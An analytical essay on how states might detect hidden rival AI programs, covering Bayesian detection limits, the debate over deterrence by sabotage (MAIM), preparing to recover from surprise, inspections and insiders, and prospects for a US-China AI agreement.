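Suppose a state starts with a 0.3 probability that a rival has a hidden program. If such a program needs a large new building, each of the state's sources has a 0.8 chance of finding it. There is a 0.3 chance that the program doesn't need one, in which case every source misses it. Each source therefore has an overall detection probability of 0.56. If two fully independent sources with that detection probability found nothing, the probability of a hidden program would fall from 0.3 to 0.08. Because the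 state's sources all depend on the same assumption about the building, two of them reduce it only to 0.12, and no number of extra sources can reduce it below 0.11. As the probability nears that limit, the state would learn more by questioning whether a program needs the building than by buying another satellite.

According to Bar, Israeli intelligence interpreted Egyptian and Syrian troop movements before the October 1973 war as an exercise. American intelligence accepted this view, presuming that Israel knew its neighbors best, and then passed it back as its own, which the Israelis took as confirmation. American, British, French and Israeli intelligence made a similar mistake before Iran's 1979 revolution, when they all relied on the Shah's security service to judge how stable his government was, although that service was unlikely to admit that it was failing.

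The mistake about uranium ore had a similar effect on American forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb. Analysts can look for this problem by asking what single mistake would make all their sources wrong.

### Whether to act on an apparent lead

Suppose a government that believes it is ahead in AI is deciding whether to slow its developers down for a year of safety work. If it slows down, it gains 10 if no rival has a hidden program, but loses 90 if one does, because that rival may overtake it. If p is the probability of a hidden program, slowing down gains 10(1 − p) − 90p on average, or 10 − 100p. The government should therefore slow down only if p is below 0.1.

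The two searches lead to opposite decisions. With a detection probability of 0.8, p is 0.08 and acting gains about 2 on average. With a detection probability of 0.4, p is 0.20 and acting loses about 10. The government found nothing in either case, so its decision depends on how good it thinks the search was. If h is 0.3, the detection probability has to be above about 0.74 for acting to gain on average. Nobody has measured the detection probability for hidden AI computing nearly that precisely.

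The government may do better to search again before acting. Suppose a second, independent search would find a hidden program with probability 0.8, and the government acts only if this search also finds nothing. In the less favorable case, where acting at once would lose 10, the government gains about 4 on average. In the more favorable case, it gains about 8 instead of 2. A good second search is therefore worth waiting for in both cases, unless the delay does more harm than the search adds.

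One objection is that a hidden program may be too small to matter. Large programs are easier to find, so most of the programs that a search misses are small. Suppose that of 1,000 rivals, 100 have a large hidden program and 200 have a small one. A search finds a large program with probability 0.8 and a small one with probability 0.3, so the searches miss 20 large programs and 140 small ones. When a search finds nothing, the probability that the rival has a hidden program is about 0.19, but the probability that it has a large one is only about 0.02. If only large programs can cause the loss of 90, the government should act.

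But an AI program's size is a poor measure of its danger, because a small program could run a stolen model or use AI to find software flaws. In this example, the government should still act unless nearly half of the small programs are as dangerous as the large ones, which might be true when the decision is about cyber defense.

Another objection is that waiting can do harm. The example gives waiting a value of zero, but a government that waits, keeping its developers at full speed, may cause the accident that the safety work was meant to prevent. In RAND's mathematical model of this dilemma, a state weighs the benefits of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first against the risks of hurrying. If waiting has a value of −5 in the example, the government should act whenever p is below 0.15. If the value is below about −10, the government should act even after the poor search. Fear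 of a hidden program is therefore not a sufficient reason to race, because racing can itself cause an accident.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could also threaten to wreck any dangerous program it finds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a system of such threats called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It argues that sole control of superintelligence could let one state dominate all the others, so rivals would sabotage a state's project before it succeeded. They might begin by secretly corrupting training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes. Expecting this should deter every state from trying to race ahead. The paper says it is describing a situation that may soon exist and suggesting how to keep it stable,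 and is not calling for attacks.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state would almost certainly notice a nuclear attack, but MAIM requires it to detect a rival's research project before the project succeeds, so a hidden program is a serious problem for the scheme.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies can count chips and data centers but may miss a better algorithm, and that a breakthrough could come too fast for them to report it. American intelligence would also have to watch many laboratories in a country with few limits on domestic surveillance. Arnold's main example of a missed advance, DeepSeek's R1, is fairly weak because DeepSeek had published most of its method. But a state that fears sabotage still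 has good reason to spread false information that makes its progress look slower than it is.

Even a state with good information might not know when to act. Peter Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, but AI development has no equivalent. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, also considers the red lines unclear and hard to monitor. A rival could also increase its computing power in small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack.

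The opposite mistake, an attack on a harmless project, may be more likely than it seems. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. The state's intelligence agencies would raise the alarm with probability 0.8 if the rival were close and 0.1 if it were not. By Bayes's rule, about 70 percent of alarms would be false. These numbers are illustrative too, but false alarms usually outnumber true ones when the danger is rare. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warn that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

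Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The threat of such strikes may also be too weak to deter, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, and so has little to lose by continuing.

In their reply to the critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They think states would threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to agree on warnings, verification and gradual steps. They propose a red line at AI research that runs without any human involvement. They argue that even vague red lines can deter, since no rival has taken down the American power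 grid although nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond. They expect months or years to pass between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. They also note that frontier data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race without MAIM would have the same problem, but this doesn't make hidden programs easier to find. The threat of sabotage may also lead to more hidden programs, as the threat of attack does in Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war. MAIM works best against the largest data centers, which are the hardest to hide, and much less well against a smaller project that uses stolen weights or better methods.

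The scheme also conflicts with protecting AI models from theft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to look in and cause damage. A developer can't easily build such selective defenses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very hard to sabotage by cyberattack or other covert means, deterrence would depend only on missiles and be dangerously unstable.

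In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, who had earlier written one of the critiques with Wildeford, roughly estimates the chance that the threat would work. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give a chance of about 25 percent. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show how an argument can be unlikely to hold even when each step is more likely than not. Delaney adds that even a working standoff might end with one state trying to reach superintelligence in secret, so maintaining the standoff would depend on verification.

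### Research and recovery

The United States responded to Sputnik partly by creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now called DARPA, in February 1958. ARPA first took charge of military space research. In 1959 it also took on Vela, a program to detect nuclear tests, which made tests harder for other countries to hide. In the 1970s it helped develop stealth aircraft, which the United States used to surprise its rivals.

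ARPA was an odd remedy for Sputnik, since the government's main mistake had been about public opinion, which a research agency could not fix. But such an agency does help with another cause of surprise. The Bureau of Ordnance dismissed the report on Japan's oxygen torpedo because its own engineers had given up on the idea. A government is less likely to make this mistake if it keeps researching ideas that seem unlikely to work. It is hard to say how many surprises ARPA has prevented.

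The National Academies committee gives the US Army similar advice in its 2026 report. It thinks the Army should watch for early signs of new technology, but that the ability to adapt matters more than accurate prediction. An organization that plans around predictable projects tends to freeze when something unexpected happens, then rush its countermeasures and make mistakes. The committee also judges that a missed innovation is more likely to harm national security than a failed one, which is a reason to fund some long shots.

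The committee warns the Army against relying too heavily on commercial products. Companies have little reason to develop a technology that only one customer will buy. This warning matters less for frontier AI, where the civilian market is huge and private companies already lead. An army could not easily build its own frontier model, but it could employ enough specialists to understand what the companies have made and what a rival might do with it.

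Bar makes the strongest case for preparing to recover. He distinguishes between surprise by a threat that a state knew about but thought improbable and surprise by one it never considered. A state can recover quickly from the first kind because it already has people who understand the enemy. If it never considered the threat, it may need years to train linguists and find sources, and extra money shortens this only slightly. After Pearl Harbor, American suspicion of Japanese Americans made it harder to recruit the linguists the country lacked.

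Bar compares how Israel dealt with different enemies in the Middle East war that began in October 2023. Israel failed to foresee the Hamas attack, but it had studied Hamas and Hezbollah so closely that it soon went on the offensive against both. It knew much less about the Houthis in Yemen and took longer to deal with them. The same intelligence services were involved, so much of the difference is probably due to how well they knew each enemy, although Yemen is also much farther away. But Israel knew Hezbollah well because it had treated it as a main threat for years, and no state can study every possible enemy so thoroughly. Bar's more practical suggestion is to list unlikely but dangerous possibilities, decide what early signs would point to each, and make sure in advance that some people know the subject.

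A government that can recover from a surprise has less need to predict it, as the earlier example shows. Suppose that better cyber defenses and backup systems reduce the loss from a hidden program from 90 to 30. The threshold for p below which the government should act on its lead then rises from 0.1 to 0.25. It can now act even after the poor search, without learning more about its rival. These preparations also help against accidents and criminals, even if the hidden program doesn't exist.

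Several RAND researchers now recommend this approach for AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller say the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. Brian Jackson argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that a country that handles accidents and misuse well could gain more from AI in the long run than the country that develops it first.

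Recovery takes time, so the argument depends on how quickly a rival could turn a lead into a decisive advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and expects many of its benefits to take years because factories and experiments are slow. If he is right, a surprised state can catch up or adapt, but it may not get the chance if automated research lets a small lead grow very quickly. The sudden jump in Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities fits Mazarr's prediction of uneven progress, but it also shows that a dangerous ability can arrive faster than defenders can fix their software.

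Two parts of Mazarr's plan conflict. He wants the United States and China to reassure each other with transparency and promises not to attack each other's AI projects, but he also wants the United States to protect its AI infrastructure by hiding and dispersing parts of it. Hiding infrastructure would make it safer from attack but harder for China to distinguish from a secret program.

### Inspectors and insiders

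Inspections can make detection more likely, mainly at sites a state has declared. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest devices that verify where chips are and AI systems that help inspect data centers without exposing their secrets, though they admit this work is at an early stage. Such tools could show that a known data center is not running a forbidden project, but they would reveal little about a site inspectors had never heard of. Iraq's secret uranium enrichment escaped inspectors before 1991 for the same reason.

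Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, consider useful inspections almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal document and then a phishing campaign with no visible change in the equipment. This is a good argument against trying to verify how a state uses its models, but a weaker one against limiting how much computing power a state has, because inspectors can count chips.

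People inside a program can explain what a building is for, as Pasechnik did for Biopreparat. They may have a different motive from most defectors. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), the former CIA officer Thomas Mulligan writes that many potential sources have mixed feelings about their work on AI, and that some care much less about which country wins than about whether the technology will be safe. He wants all CIA officers who recruit sources to learn basic AI terms, since an officer who has never heard of extreme ultraviolet lithography won't recognize a valuable remark about it.

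AI also makes human sources less reliable. Mulligan warns that someone with a plausible job title could use a language model to invent years of consistent secret reports and support them with fake documents and photographs. Fabricators did serious damage even without such tools. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States publicly relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up stories about mobile biological weapons laboratories.

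A whistleblower channel gives insiders a safer way to report than contacting a foreign spy. California's SB 53 protects some employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers. This may help American officials learn what American companies are doing, but it won't help them discover a secret Chinese project. That would require an agreement protecting people who report their own government to foreigners. Few governments would accept one, and a government running a secret program would be the least likely to honor it. Offering asylum to insiders who manage to leave is more realistic.

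### Would China keep an agreement?

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on an AI treaty. They say that China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. They also say that American courts would enforce the treaty at home, while the Communist Party could ignore it. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. China is also behind in advanced chips and models, so it would gain if only the United States slowed down. They recommend that the United States move as fast as it can and deny China chips, tools and access to models.

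Biopreparat supports Dodge and Hochberg's warning about cheating. But their plan to deny China technology relies on the kind of monitoring they think would fail under a treaty. They want strict controls on chips, including those already in use, and their own examples of smuggling and cloud access show serious gaps in the current controls. If the United States can track chips well enough to deny them to China, it could use some of the same methods to check an agreement. If it can't, both the controls and the agreement will have large gaps.

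China's record on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, offers evidence for both sides. China had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used in foam insulation, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions were rising again, and the next year they used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell. The case suggests that China may correct a violation when others can prove it, at least if private companies are at fault and the gas has little strategic value. A secret government AI project would be a much harder test, and other countries could not detect it by sampling the air.

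China would also need its own reasons to comply. Delaney argues that if China feared superintelligence enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own work as part of a mutual slowdown. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could push both governments toward agreements they can enforce. That is plausible, but each side would again have to notice when the other cheated.

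An agreement with China can be useful to the United States even without trust, provided it improves US knowledge enough. Inspections might raise the detection probability from 0.4 to 0.8, but a ban also gives a state a reason to hide work it would otherwise have done openly. If the ban also raised h, the prior probability of a hidden program, from 0.3 to 0.5, the probability of a hidden program after a failed search would fall only from 0.20 to 0.17, which is still too high to act on in the earlier example. With a detection probability of 0.9, it would fall to 0.09. A state may therefore feel much safer under an agreement with weak inspections than the slight improvement in its safety justifies.

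The two governments are still far from an agreement of that kind. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* suggested that a shared fear of cyberattacks by powerful models could lead to a credible dialogue on AI safety, but noted that the same models were increasing calls in Washington for tighter controls on China and that Beijing was ready to retaliate. Axios reported that after President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Reuters reported.

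An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would also make sabotage on mistaken evidence less likely by giving officials someone to call before they acted on a false alarm. But neither government announced inspections or limits on computing, so for now each has to find the other's hidden programs by itself.
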